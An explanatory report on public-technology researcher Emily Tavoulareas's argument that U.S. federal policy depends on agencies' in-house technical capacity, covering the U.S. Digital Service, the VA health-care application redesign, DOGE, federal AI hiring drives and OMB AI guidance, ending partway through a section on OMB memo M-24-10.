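# Emily Tavoulareas on U.S. federal AI policy and technical capacity in government

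## Who is Emily Tavoulareas, and what has she said about AI?

Emily Tavoulareas is a researcher and teacher who studies how governments use digital technology. Between 2013 and 2018, she worked with the U.S. Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and the White House, helping to found the U.S. Digital Service's first team inside a federal agency and later advising the U.S. Chief Technology Officer. She mainly argues that governments go wrong when they treat a policy and the technology that carries it out as separate problems. She has said a good deal about government technology but very little about AI.

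The U.S. Digital Service (USDS) was a White House unit of technologists, launched in 2014 to improve government services. Most accounts of it begin with healthcare.gov, the federal health-insurance website that failed when it opened in 2013 and that a group of technologists helped rescue. USDS worked with more than 30 agencies in its first decade, according to the government's own summary, *10 years of the U.S. Digital Service* (2024). Its projects ranged from veterans' services to a pilot that let people file taxes online directly with the Internal Revenue Service. On January 20, 2025, President Trump renamed it the U.S. DOGE Service, after the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), his administration's cost-cutting effort.

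Trump did this by executive order, a president's written instruction to federal agencies. An order needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it. Much of federal AI policy has been made and revoked this way. President Biden issued a long set of instructions on AI in the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). Fifteen months later, Trump signed an order to cull Biden's AI policies, as O'Brien and Parvini reported in *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies* (2025). Policy on agencies' own use of AI has been steadier. Three administrations in a row have made adoption a priority, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*.

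Executive orders tend to be broad, so the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, supplies the detail in memos. An OMB memo on AI sets out what agencies must do to comply with an order, which uses of AI the rules cover and when the work is due. Somebody in each agency then has to do that work, and Tavoulareas writes about this part of government.

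### From the VA to Georgetown

Tavoulareas graduated in 2004 from William & Mary, in Virginia, where she studied government and international affairs, and later earned a master's degree in international affairs at American University. Her fellowship biography, Siegel Family Endowment's *Emily Tavoulareas*, lists jobs on the design and product side of technology, as a product manager, service designer, user researcher and programme designer.

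At the VA, she co-founded the department's USDS team and worked on modernising the form veterans use to apply for health care. She and colleagues at the VA Center for Innovation also piloted human-centred design, a method that starts from a service's users and what they are trying to do. She then helped to spread the method. She later worked at the White House as Senior Policy Advisor to the U.S. Chief Technology Officer.

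William & Mary's *How Technology Policy Can Address Human Needs* recounts how she described the VA work to public-policy students on a visit to her old university. The systems had worked badly and failed many veterans. She gave more credit to the team's approach, which put veterans at the centre of the discussions and data-gathering, than to the new technology. She told the students the goal was to "understand what people need, and then get it to them". This is her own account of her team's work, and it includes no figures on how many more veterans got care.

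After leaving government, she worked as an independent adviser, taught at Columbia University and was a fellow at Georgetown University's Beeck Center in 2021–22. By early 2023 she was Managing Chair of the Georgetown Initiative on Tech & Society, which brings together researchers and teachers from across the university.

Tavoulareas is probably now an independent researcher who also teaches at the McCourt School of Public Policy, as described in FWD50's *Emily Tavoulareas*, a conference biography that looks more recent than the others. By February 2025 she was describing herself as an adjunct professor and researcher at the McCourt School, and Tech Policy Press' *Emily Tavoulareas* gives the same title. The McCourt School's *Emily Tavoulareas* and Data & Society's *Public Technology Leadership Collaborative* still give her title as Managing Chair, but she no longer appears on Georgetown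 Tech & Society's *People*, the initiative's own list. The Data & Society page also lists her on the steering committee of the collaborative, a peer-learning network for officials and scholars.

### Where her views are on record

Her fullest statement in her own voice is *DOGE Understands Something the US Policy Establishment Does Not* (2025), an essay published in the online magazine Tech Policy Press on February 18. She wrote it less than a month after USDS was renamed, when the new management had already fired many of the staff, including the person in charge of information security for VA.gov, the veterans' website she counts among the unit's greatest successes. The essay is angry, and she had a stake in the matter. Awkwardly for her own side, she thinks DOGE understood that controlling technical systems means controlling government, after she and her colleagues had failed for ten years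 to convince lawmakers, academics and journalists of this.

Tavoulareas speaks at greater length, and more calmly, in *Revisiting the Origins of Civic Tech*, an interview published in 2025 by Donald Moynihan, a scholar of public administration. He also interviewed Kathy Pham, another founding member of USDS, who teaches at the Harvard Kennedy School. The two mostly answer separately, so it is usually clear who holds which view. Tavoulareas defines civic tech as designing and delivering technology that improves people's access to government programmes and services. Asked what the movement had learned, the first lesson she gives is that "technology is neither the problem nor the solution", because nothing really changes unless somebody deals with the conditions that cause a problem. The interview does not mention AI.

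Both texts build on United States Digital Service Origins, an independent oral history that has taken up much of Tavoulareas's time since she left government. She and Pham spent six years putting it together. It contains nearly 50 interviews with people who conceived, launched and shaped the unit between 2009 and 2015, according to Digital Government Hub's *United States Digital Service Origins* (2025). The site publishes the complete transcripts, a timeline and a set of takeaways, according to the Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard research centre with which Pham is affiliated. Readers can therefore check the curators' conclusions against the interviews.

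The curators accept that the healthcare.gov rescue mattered, but they trace the origins of USDS to years of earlier groundwork by people trying to modernise government from inside and outside. The Shorenstein Center's *The Story of the United States Digital Service* also highlights "optimize for results, not optics" as a value from the unit's early days.

The other conclusions that Tavoulareas and Pham set out for Moynihan are about method. They credit small cross-functional teams that combined skills such as engineering, design and procurement and had the backing of an agency's top leadership. These teams mostly arrived without a remedy in mind. Before recommending anything, they ran a discovery sprint, usually two weeks of watching how a service worked and talking to the civil servants, contractors and members of the public who dealt with it. They worked alongside the agency's own engineers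 and its contractors. Tavoulareas and Pham also stress early investment in hiring and say the technology was usually the easy part.

The archive is good evidence of how the founders of USDS understood their work, but weaker evidence that the work succeeded for the reasons they give. Two founding members interviewed their colleagues and peers, and there is no comparison group of agencies that tried something else. The archive also covers a period that ends in 2015, seven years before the release of ChatGPT, so anyone who applies its lessons to AI is extending them to a technology the interviewees were not dealing with at the time.

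### Her remarks on AI

The earliest remarks come from early 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old. During the same campus visit, Tavoulareas hosted the first episode of William & Mary's *Democracy Initiative Podcast*, a conversation with three of the university's professors. The Supreme Court had just heard *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about whether online platforms are liable for content that their software recommends. She returned to the case more than once, asking whether an algorithm makes an editorial decision when it chooses what people see, and whether it matters that software is choosing instead of a human. About generative AI, she said only that it raises a lot of questions about knowledge and how people create it, and she asked her guests for their thoughts.

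She made one claim of her own, that much about products and the algorithms that power them cannot be fully predicted until "actual humans are using them in the environment that they live in". She was responding to the political scientist Jaime Settle, who had pointed out that even the companies' staff do not fully understand why their algorithms produce what they do. Her remark concerns the algorithms behind consumer products, and she did not develop it, but it fits the habits of USDS, where teams went to look at a service in use before deciding what was wrong with it.

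The guests expressed stronger opinions in the episode than Tavoulareas, who hosted it. Margaret Hu, a law professor, recommended looking closely at the European Union's risk-based AI Act, then still a proposal, and said the United States should take the idea of an AI Bill of Rights seriously. Tavoulareas took no position on either.

Her one direct criticism of AI came two years later, in two sentences of the Tech Policy Press essay. Tavoulareas writes that AI has replaced the design methods that produced some of the most "disruptive" digital products, and that the products have since got worse. She says Google search has degraded, "slop" (low-quality generated content) has overrun social media and the internet, and Apple had to withdraw its AI news summaries because of blatant inaccuracies.

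In the paragraphs before those two sentences, Tavoulareas describes design as a way of understanding and solving a problem for somebody else, which has little to do with how a screen looks. It requires designers to suspend their assumptions, listen to people and put those people's needs first. The procedures and internal priorities of large organisations reward other things. Her example is Nokia, which she says lost the mobile-phone market because it valued only the information it could measure. Design counters this partly by making people's priorities visible when managers make decisions. In government, even listening to people could be difficult. She complains that it took ten years to convince the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a branch of OMB, that user research is legal.

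Tavoulareas complains that companies stopped finding out what people needed and put in AI instead, then asks whom technology serves once nobody is focusing on people. She applies the same test to DOGE in the rest of the essay, objecting that its stated aims concern efficiency, costs and software, while the old USDS mission concerned better services. An agency could fail that test with a chatbot or with an ordinary web form.

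The passage gives little support for its explanation of why those products declined. She cites no research, and one thing following another does not show that the first caused the second. The writer Cory Doctorow coined her word for the decline, "enshittification", to describe platforms that first treat their users well and then exploit them for profit, which can happen without AI. Her strongest example is Apple. In January 2025, after the BBC had complained about a false headline, the company suspended a feature that summarized alerts from news apps. This shows that Apple released the feature before it was reliable, but reveals little about how Apple designed it. All three examples are from early 2025 or before, so they are not evidence of what AI can do now, at the end of 2026.

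She does not call AI useless or dangerous in the essay, or advise agencies to avoid it. She also does not consider whether a team that had done its user research properly might then use AI well, which seems the obvious next question for someone with her background.

Tavoulareas appears to have made no public statement on federal AI policy, including the 2023 executive order, OMB's AI memos, the hiring of AI specialists and later policies. Two related documents from Georgetown can't be treated as statements of her views. The Massive Data Institute's *MDI Community Members Reflect on Biden’s AI Executive Order* gathers reactions from professors and students at the university, but not from her. *Provisioning Digital Tools and Systems for Government Use* (2025), a paper on how government acquires its technology, thanks her and seventeen other people for their feedback at a workshop. She is neither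 an author nor a co-signer, so its recommendations can't be attributed to her. Her views on an AI order or an OMB memo have to be inferred from her arguments about government technology in general.

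## Why does she say policy depends on technical capacity inside agencies?

Technical capacity means an agency's own ability, through its staff, systems and authority, to choose, build, buy and run technology. Tavoulareas's case for it starts with the claim that technology "IS the service", rather than something an agency adds to it. She compares this to modern cars, which she calls computers wrapped in metal. People who apply for a benefit usually depend on a form, a database and a payment system, and if those fail, the policy never reaches them. Technical systems can therefore speed up a policy or block it, whatever policymakers intended.

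She says that over several decades the government handed the building of these systems to private companies through multi-billion-dollar contracts. Most civil servants now "manage" the work of contractors and consultants instead of designing or building systems themselves. Policy experts treated implementation (the work of turning a law or order into a functioning service) as an afterthought. She blames a broad "policy establishment", in which she includes officials, politicians, and the journalists and scholars who follow them.

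She calls this separation of policy from technology a root cause of the government's dysfunction, but leaves mostly implicit how one leads to the other. Presumably, people who write a policy without knowing what the systems can do will not foresee where it will fail. When it fails, the people who understand the system work for a contractor, and the agency may have nobody who can tell what went wrong or what to ask for.

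Some of these steps have better support than others. Kathy Pham, who co-curated the oral history with Tavoulareas, cites the healthcare.gov rescue as proof that policy and technology are tightly linked. Tavoulareas gives no figures for how much work moved to contractors or when. She also cites no source for her claim that the government wastes billions of dollars a year on software that doesn't work or isn't necessary. Her view of policy experts comes from ten years of trying to persuade them and from teaching at several universities.

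Tavoulareas calls technology the "spinal cord" of government, but also says it is neither the problem nor the solution. In her interview with Moynihan, she says the real problems are institutional and have built up over decades in rules and organisations. The public encounters those problems through technical systems because nearly everything an agency does now runs through them. Any repair has to go through those systems too, but an agency that replaces a website without changing its rules or organisation will change very little.

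USDS teams often started with a broken website and traced its problems to procurement, hiring, outdated or misread policies, convoluted business processes, or several of these at once.

### The VA health-care application

The best-documented project from Tavoulareas's time at the VA is its online health-care application, though she doesn't discuss it in the essay or the interview. Veterans apply for VA health care on a form called the 10-10EZ. The old online version was a fillable PDF that needed Adobe Acrobat and, in practice, Internet Explorer. About 70% of visitors saw an error message when they tried to apply, according to the U.S. Digital Service's *Simplifying Veteran-facing Services with Vets.gov*, and only about 8% of applications since 2012 had arrived online. Matt Cutts, who then ran USDS, explained in an interview for Farrell (2018), *This simple technological fix helped veterans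 get health benefits*, that the message told people to update Acrobat when they needed an older version.

Marina Nitze, the VA's chief technology officer from 2013 to January 2017, says in Statecraft's *How to Salvage the VA* that officials there read the low numbers as proof that veterans didn't use the internet. Her recollection that only eight veterans had ever used the form can't be right, because the official average was 62 a day.

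The team found the real cause by watching people. Researchers recorded Dominic, a homeless veteran who had written to President Obama about his difficulties, as he tried to apply for care. He failed twelve times, even though he qualified. The website wouldn't open on his first try, and at a library he got one page to load but not the next. When he phoned the VA, somebody hung up on him. Nitze thinks the two-and-a-half-minute video did a lot to persuade colleagues who had no idea this was happening.

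The team then built an ordinary web form that worked on phones, tested it with Dominic and other veterans, and released it on June 30, 2016. Online applications rose from 62 a day to more than 500. The Belfer Center's *Improving Veterans’ Digital Experience Across Presidential Administrations* gives 120,000 in the first four months, compared with 52,000 in all of 2015. The baselines don't match, since 62 a day is about 23,000 a year, but applications increased several-fold by either measure.

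Cutts told Farrell that half the veterans who used the new form learned within ten minutes whether they were eligible, while paper applicants had waited 137 days on average. This compares the faster half of one group with the average of the other, so it probably overstates the new form's advantage somewhat.

It is also unclear how many of the new online applicants would otherwise have applied on paper. The VA received 582,000 applications of all kinds in 2015, and USDS expected more than half to come in online by 2017, so part of the rise must have been people switching from other routes. Dominic's experience suggests that others would not have got through at all.

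The surge exposed another fault. The VA's back-end processing made errors and often required manual work by staff, which was manageable with a few applications a day but not with 500. Nitze refused an instruction to turn off the new form, and the two teams fixed the main problems after a few hectic weeks.

Every kind of fault on Tavoulareas's list turned up somewhere in this work:

- **Procurement:** the VA had paid millions of dollars for the tool that wouldn't open.
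- **Hiring:** Nitze couldn't find suitable developers, designers and researchers through the department's normal process.
- **Rules:** VA policy ruled out commercial cloud hosting, because investigators were used to impounding physical computers. Nitze heard the objection that nobody could "put the cloud in an evidence bag".
- **Business processes:** staff had to correct applications by hand after veterans had submitted them.

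The case gives less support to her complaint about outsourcing. *Achieving Veteran-Centered Design* (Gerding, 2025) reports that contractors were on the design team for Vets.gov, the new website that hosted the form. Three contractor teams also worked on the 2018 relaunch of VA.gov. The difference was that the VA now had its own staff who could direct the work. Cutts thought contractors often wanted to do the right thing but were held back partly by contracts that fixed every requirement at the start. An agency could keep technical judgement in-house and still buy a great deal from outside. Tavoulareas seems to accept this, since she told Moynihan that any lasting change must include helping government buy technology well.

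Nitze led the project, and Tavoulareas was one of several people who made it possible. She was at the VA Center for Innovation when Nitze gathered a group to write the plan that led to Vets.gov. She was also on the project team for *Toward A Veteran Centered VA*, a study of veterans' needs by Ruskin, Schleuning and colleagues. After Nitze left in January 2017, Tavoulareas and others occupied Nitze's old office to keep the digital team visible to the new leadership.

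Almost all the government experience that Tavoulareas draws on in the essay and the interview comes from the VA and USDS. None of her examples comes from her time advising the U.S. Chief Technology Officer, which appears only in the biographical notes. This is a gap because she makes claims about how policymakers think, and she would have been closest to them in that White House post. Her evidence comes instead from the people who had to deliver the results.

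### The dispute over user research

Many VA officials believed that research like the team's work with Dominic was illegal because of the Paperwork Reduction Act, which was meant to spare the public from needless government forms. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the branch of OMB that Tavoulareas complains about, enforces the act by reviewing agencies' plans to collect information.

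An agency that wants to ask ten or more members of the public the same question generally needs OIRA's approval. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Customer Experience Research, Usability Testing, and the Paperwork Reduction Act* (2025), the agency publishes a notice and takes comments for 60 days, then sends its request to OIRA and takes comments for another 30. The process takes at least 90 days, on top of the agency's internal review, so a team can't use it to test a new page every week. Nitze recalls that VA staff read the rule too strictly and thought that talking to more than nine veterans in a year would break the law.

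OIRA had said in 2016 that the Paperwork Reduction Act did not necessarily cover what agencies learn by watching people use a digital service and talking to them without a script. But confusion about the law continued. Eight years later, Revesz (2024), in *Supporting Usability Testing Through Paperwork Reduction Act Flexibilities*, a memo he issued as head of OIRA, told agencies they could watch any number of people use a form or website and ask them questions, scripted or not, as part of the test. He acknowledged that the confusion had been a barrier for some agencies. Bain and Pahlka (2024), in *A win for good government and commonsense*, welcomed the memo for addressing it.

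Tavoulareas's "ten years" is about right if she is counting from the launch of USDS in 2014 to this memo. But it overstates OIRA's resistance, because the office had conceded much of the point in 2016. The U.S. Digital Service's *User Research and the Paperwork Reduction Act* lists the VA application among seven projects as research that needed no approval. The law had always allowed for this work, but too few people inside agencies knew that or felt able to act on it. This is arguably a better example of missing capacity than the one she gives, a review office that took a decade to persuade.

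### What she thinks DOGE understood

Tavoulareas told Moynihan that DOGE and the old USDS started from the same premise, that the government was failing to deliver on its promises to the public. She finds this uncomfortable. She thinks DOGE knew where power lay, because it went to IT and operations before policy offices. By her account, it entered USDS first, then the Office of Personnel Management (federal human resources), then the General Services Administration (operations and technology contracts), and only then the Treasury.

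The first stop is certain, since DOGE began by taking over USDS. Tavoulareas gives no dates or sources for the other three, and DOGE's people reached all of them within a few weeks, so their order is doubtful. Even basic facts about DOGE are hard to establish. *Watchdog puts new numbers on the size of DOGE* (Newhouse, 2026) reported that agencies refused to give information to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, when it tried to work out DOGE's size.

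Her point doesn't depend much on whether the Treasury came third or fourth. A bigger difficulty is that the choice of targets fits her explanation but would fit a simple search for savings too, since these agencies also manage personnel, contracts and payments.

She sees three differences between USDS and its successor, DOGE. The mission changed from improving services to efficiency and cost-cutting. The structure changed too, because USDS had been part of the office of the federal Chief Information Officer, while DOGE became a separate unit that she likens in rank to the National Security Council. Some people at USDS had wanted that status for it during Obama's second term. Staffing also differed, as DOGE overwhelmingly sought engineers and developers, while USDS had also relied on designers and product managers.

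Others in civic tech concede less. Merici Vinton, a former deputy head of Direct File, the Internal Revenue Service's free tax-filing tool, said in Route Fifty's *Civic tech leaders worry DOGE is ‘tarnishing’ its tools to improve government* that there is "no overlap" between DOGE and civic tech, and that DOGE had "built nothing".

DOGE's temporary organisation, the part with a fixed end date, expired on July 4, 2026. It had in practice shut down late in 2025 (Williams, 2026, *DOGE's official July 4 expiration date leaves a lasting legacy*), and its staff had already moved on (Bogardus and Waldman, 2026, *DOGE self-deletes on July 4th*). DOGE claimed to have saved $215 billion, but its published receipts do not fully document that figure, and its original target was $2 trillion (Mion, 2026, *DOGE website deactivates after reaching self-termination deadline*). Moynihan complained that it closed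 without even a final report.

### Where the argument is weak

DOGE's record supports only part of Tavoulareas's argument. Its staff gained a great deal of power by taking control of systems, as she says. But neither that control nor DOGE's disputed savings figure shows that any public service got better. She never claims that control is enough, and this result is what we would expect if, as she argues, the real faults lie deeper. Mikey Dickerson, the first head of USDS, made a similar point when he told Route Fifty he hoped DOGE's failure would lead to reform of "the core problems in hiring and procurement".

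Tavoulareas says that technology can block a policy, but political leaders also decide what technical capacity is for and whether it survives. The VA's digital team needed a sponsor when Trump first took office in 2017. Nitze won over the new White House by promising to save a billion dollars a year on IT, and the team kept its work. By June 2025, the second Trump administration was reportedly shutting down Direct File, although users rated it highly. A skilled team inside the agency could build the service but could not protect it.

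Another weakness is that most of the evidence comes from insiders. Nitze and Cutts were describing work they had led, and Nick Sinai, lead author of the Belfer Center's case study, has written a book with Nitze. Gerding is an outside academic, but he based his chapter on three interviews, all with people from USDS or its VA team, and he warns that readers can't generalise from it. Like the oral history, these accounts lack a comparison group.

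People in the field have noticed the problem too. The Federation of American Scientists and Georgetown's Beeck Center gathered the views of more than 100 practitioners for a review of the past decade. Digital teams had no shared definition of good work and were "effectively grading their own homework", according to the federation's *What We Recommend for Building Better Digital Service Teams, Initiatives, and Results*. The practitioners also worried that good teams had rarely changed how the rest of their agency worked. In *What Did Civic Tech Learn in the Last Decade?*, her summary of the project, Vinton calls for common benchmarks such as downtime, user satisfaction and take-up among eligible people.

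Tavoulareas would probably object to a demand for more numbers. She told Moynihan that policy circles worship quantitative data and value only what they can measure, although people can learn little from numbers about how or why things happen. She was shocked to find the same attitude in policy schools. The VA form illustrates her concern, because officials drew the wrong conclusion from a figure for online applications when they could have found the cause by watching one veteran try to apply.

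But watching Dominic showed only why the form failed, not whether teams like Nitze's generally do better than the alternatives. Nitze values measurement more than Tavoulareas does. She says her team had to use data to prove that its pilot worked, and she credits much of the VA's later improvement to Robert McDonald, the secretary who tied customer-service measurements to managers' performance plans.

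Government researchers can also run controlled tests on this kind of work. The Congressional Research Service describes a General Services Administration test that found that moving the instructions on a form affected whether people completed it. Under the 2024 memo, however, a study that draws statistically rigorous conclusions about cause and effect still needs OIRA's approval. A digital team can start watching users straight away, but it may have to wait three months or more to collect the evidence that would test Tavoulareas's argument.

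## What kind of technical staff does she think government needs?

Tavoulareas wants small teams of engineers, designers, product managers and people who understand procurement to work beside the civil servants who already run a service. She and Pham described most of this model in a joint answer when Moynihan asked why USDS had succeeded. Speaking only for herself, Tavoulareas also objects to DOGE's preference for engineers and worries that outsiders stop being useful if they stay in government too long.

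### Why engineers are not enough

Tavoulareas and Pham say that USDS teams got a candid view of what was going wrong because they worked with front-line staff who rarely spoke to the agency's leadership. Backing from senior officials presumably mattered most when the teams tried to fix those problems, since a handful of newcomers can't rewrite a contract or change a rule on their own.

USDS still publishes its guide to discovery sprints, under its DOGE name. The guide gives an invented example of an agency that is slow to process benefit applications and is about to spend $6 million on new servers. A sprint team visits the office that files the paperwork and learns that staff there file it again if they hear nothing for a week. The office that receives the paperwork handles it in batches, three days a week, and doesn't know why it gets so many duplicates. Applicants who move house have to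 start over. Faster servers would probably deliver the duplicates sooner without fixing these problems.

An engineer could have told the agency whether its servers were overloaded. Finding the duplicates required someone to sit in both offices and talk to applicants, which is closer to a designer's job. A product manager, who decides what a team should build and in what order, would then have to choose what to fix first. Someone who knew procurement might have to stop the $6 million order.

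Tavoulareas doesn't use this example, but it fits her reasons for wanting more than engineers, including her view that procurement is a root cause of many problems. Pham's own list of skills also includes data science and keeping software running. Tavoulareas built her career in design and product jobs, so she has some stake in this argument. Still, the VA team learned why its application form was failing by watching a veteran use it, which is a design method.

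### How USDS recruited

She and Pham also credit the Talent Team that USDS created at its founding. The team defined the skills each kind of job required, then judged every candidate on technical ability ("TQ") and on how they worked with others ("EQ").

Anastasoff and Smith, the first two heads of recruitment at USDS, describe how this worked in practice in *Mobilizing Tech Talent* (2018). Ordinary federal hiring relied largely on CVs and candidates' own ratings of their skills, and most of the human-resources staff who assessed applicants didn't know the field. At USDS, people who did the same job interviewed the candidates, using coding exercises and hypothetical problems. Recruiters also approached people who had never considered working for the government. About half of the nearly 300 staff who joined in the first three years came through this active recruiting.

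The average wait between application and offer fell from 152 working days in early 2015 to 34 in mid-2017. But USDS still had to follow the ordinary rules on salaries and background checks, which generally added 40 to 60 days. More than half of the people it wanted dropped out after receiving an offer, mostly because the process was too slow and confusing. The Talent Team was also expensive, with 15 people serving an organisation of 150 by August 2017.

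### How long should outsiders stay?

Tavoulareas thinks outsiders are valuable because they don't share the norms and incentives of public institutions. She told Moynihan that if they stay too long, they adapt to the system and can no longer push it to change. She found this "extremely uncomfortable" to say while DOGE was doing so much damage, and admitted, "I'm not quite sure what to do with that."

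She doesn't say how long is too long. USDS set a limit of four years, and in GovCIO Media's *USDS Developing Innovative Approach to Private-Sector Hiring*, USDS talent director Andrea Viza treated that limit as part of a fresh approach. But according to Anastasoff and Smith, the founders had hoped to hire permanent specialists quickly and found no process for doing so. They settled for Schedule A, a hiring authority that let them recruit specialists faster but only for limited terms. The limit is therefore weak evidence of how long outsiders remain useful. Tavoulareas's own work with the VA and the White House lasted about five years.

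Her worry is also in tension with her complaint about outsourcing. If agencies need their own people to build and judge technology, and those people lose their edge after a few years, agencies have to keep replacing them. Anastasoff and Smith expected 30–40% of USDS staff to leave each year. At that rate, a team that stopped recruiting for two years would lose more than half its members.

Technical staff who serve short terms can still build things that others keep using after they leave. Staff at the VA went on using and improving the website after its first builders left. USDS also helped develop a hiring process that lets human-resources offices use subject experts to evaluate candidates, according to USDS's *How we work*.

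That person will usually be a career civil servant. Tavoulareas and Pham say that USDS supplied technical skill while long-serving officials supplied knowledge of policy and the organisation. The discovery sprint depends on this division of labour. USDS staffs its sprints with people who won't be responsible for fixing what they find, so that they see the system with fresh eyes. The agency's own staff then have to make the changes and maintain them, which is hard if none of them understands the system.

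Anastasoff and Smith say that recruiting small numbers of technologists is "necessary but not sufficient", and want government to retrain the technical staff it already has. The Federation of American Scientists found that digital-service leaders could lose sight of the larger aim, and that building a team sometimes became the measure of success.

### The AI Talent Surge

Her criteria can be applied to the two main federal drives to hire AI specialists, though the verdicts are not her own.

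President Biden began the first, the AI Talent Surge, with his October 2023 executive order. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024) describes two faster ways to hire that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) gave agencies. Direct hire authority let agencies skip the usual rating and ranking of candidates for AI posts in six job categories, including data scientist, computer scientist and IT specialist. The other let them appoint temporary staff for up to four years. By April 2024, agencies had used direct hire in about 30% of their announcements for AI-related jobs.

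The task force wanted data scientists and software engineers, but also product managers, economists, lawyers, civil-rights specialists and technical recruiters. That is close to the mix Tavoulareas and Pham recommend, although the list doesn't mention designers or procurement specialists. USDS, OPM and OMB also planned a four-month course for agencies' recruiters, which could have spread some of the Talent Team's methods.

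The surge did less to build teams. A faster hiring authority helps an agency fill a post, but it doesn't ensure that the new data scientist will have a designer to work with or access to the agency's head. The Department of Homeland Security came closer to the USDS model by using direct hire to build an AI Corps of fifty technologists.

The White House had counted more than 200 hires by July 26, 2024, according to Government Executive's *Agencies get creative to recruit AI experts*. The total reached around 250 after a year, according to *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI. Agencies outside the Defense Department had told the task force that they planned more than 500 further hires by September 2025 and currently needed over 350 more people.

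Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, praised the direct hire authority but doubted that the government had planned beyond it. OPM was more than a year and a half late meeting requirements under the AI in Government Act. Ho wanted a forecast of the AI workforce and an occupational series, an official job category. In comments published by Stanford Law School, he warned that without them the "talent surge" could become a "talent blip". Ho (2024) repeated the warning in a Washington Post essay and added that fewer than 1% of people with AI doctorates went into public service.

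His concern matters for Tavoulareas's model because teams with high turnover need a steady supply of recruits. An agency can't plan that supply if it doesn't know how many AI specialists it has or will need. The surge faced a more immediate threat when Trump revoked the order behind it.

### Tech Force and the cuts that came before it

The second Trump administration pushed almost 20,000 technology employees out of government before it began recruiting replacements, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). It also closed 18F, which co-founder Hillary Hartley described to Lawfare as essentially a consultancy inside the federal government. Moynihan, in *Government can't attract tech talent while Trump is pushing them out*, blames the departures on firings, buyouts and working conditions that drove people to resign. Those who left included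 product managers and others whom engineers depend on.

In December 2025 the administration launched Tech Force, initially aiming to recruit about 1,000 early-career technologists for two-year terms. Former government technologists welcomed another recruiting programme but found its timing ironic, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s Tech Force Treads Familiar Ground for Former Government Tech Leaders*.

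The administration told Defense One (2025) that government needed the recruits to modernise and to win the global AI race. Scott Kupor, OPM's director, also wants to correct an age imbalance, since only 7% of federal employees are under thirty. In OPM's *Making Government Cool Again*, he offers recruits two years of work with senior leaders on hard technical problems, followed by a recruiting fair with private employers. He told FedScoop that he wanted government to benefit from talented people's work and then give them the chance to move to the private sector. The two-year term fits rather well with Tavoulareas's worry about long stays.

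Hiring has been slower than Kupor hoped. He had suggested that the full cohort might be in place by the end of March 2026, but by May only 10 of the 180 to 200 people hired had started work. About 500 were at work by November 17, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Kupor said the programme was "going really well", and OPM still expects to reach 1,000. Tech Force has brought in about twice as many people as the AI Talent Surge did in its first year, though the two programmes cover different jobs.

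A lack of candidates doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Kupor (2026), in *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, told agencies on June 2 that 1,829 qualified technology candidates were available through Tech Force and other programmes. Only about 60 Tech Force recruits had started work that month. OPM finds and assesses candidates, but agencies have to hire, fund and onboard them. The Energy Department's chief information officer, Dawn Zimmer, complained that onboarding took too long. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's cloud-security programme, said the preference for veterans had made hiring difficult, and he was temporarily put on administrative leave over his post about it. USDS had also lost many candidates after interviews.

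Tech Force does well on one of Tavoulareas and Pham's criteria, because its teams report directly to agency heads or their deputies for the programme. It does less well on the mix of skills. LawAI lists software engineering, AI, cybersecurity, data analytics and technical project management, but not design or procurement. OPM has announced separate fellowships in project management and data science, but those fellows may not join the same teams.

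The recruits will also need a lot of help from career staff. Most are at the start of their careers, whereas USDS mainly sought experienced people. Tech Force expects many of the recruits' managers to come from technology companies. Those managers become full-time government employees under federal ethics rules but don't have to sell their shares, according to Fortune (2025). A team like this could have excellent engineers and nobody who knows how the agency works. LawAI worries that the teams' direct line to agency heads could make them insular. Agency leaders choose the projects, so a team may arrive to build something before anyone has checked that it addresses the real problem.

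LawAI doubts that two-year terms will change the federal workforce for long. It suggests letting people who complete the programme apply for permanent posts without competing against the general public, and sending some civil servants to work in companies for a year or two. The U.S. Digital Corps, a Biden-era fellowship for early-career technologists, already had a route into permanent federal jobs. It has survived, and its largest class yet graduated in July 2026. Kupor told the graduates that government "has starved for talent" (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*).

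Even so, 500 Tech Force recruits amount to one for every forty technology employees who were pushed out. The comparison is crude, because the departing staff did many different jobs and other programmes are hiring too. By November 2026 a Treasury unit was recruiting IT professionals again, according to FedScoop's *After broad workforce cuts, Treasury unit looks to add new IT talent* (2026). Newhouse (2026) reports in *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center* that OPM has also set a government-wide goal of at least 33% early-career workers among external hires. On Tavoulareas and Pham's account, newcomers like these work best beside people who have spent years learning how an agency runs, some of whom have just left.

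## Do federal AI orders and OMB guidance bear out her argument?

The federal AI orders and OMB memos allow a test of Tavoulareas's general claim that policy depends on technical capacity. If she is right, an agency short of technical staff should struggle to carry out AI instructions that a better-staffed agency can manage, even if OMB wrote them clearly. The judgements on federal AI policy that follow are not hers.

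### What the White House and OMB asked of agencies

The October 2023 order gave OMB 150 days to write guidance on agencies' own use of AI. OMB had to set minimum safeguards, including continuous monitoring, for AI that affects people's rights or safety, and require each agency to appoint a chief AI officer. It also had to advise agencies on testing AI and on checking vendors' claims independently. The same order began the AI Talent Surge, so its drafters can hardly have treated implementation as an afterthought, as Tavoulareas usually says policymakers do.

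The resulting memo, M-24-10, was OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It required agencies to test each AI system that could affect rights or safety, assess its likely effects, get an independent evaluation and keep monitoring it, according to Langevin's *Who Governs Government AI?* (2026), an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists. Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to comply, unless they asked for an extension by October 15, according to Biometric Update's *Federal departments agencies issue plans to implement OMB AI policy*. At least 57 agencies had a chief AI officer by July 2024, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. Appointing one was probably the easiest requirement to meet, since an agency could give the title to an existing employee.

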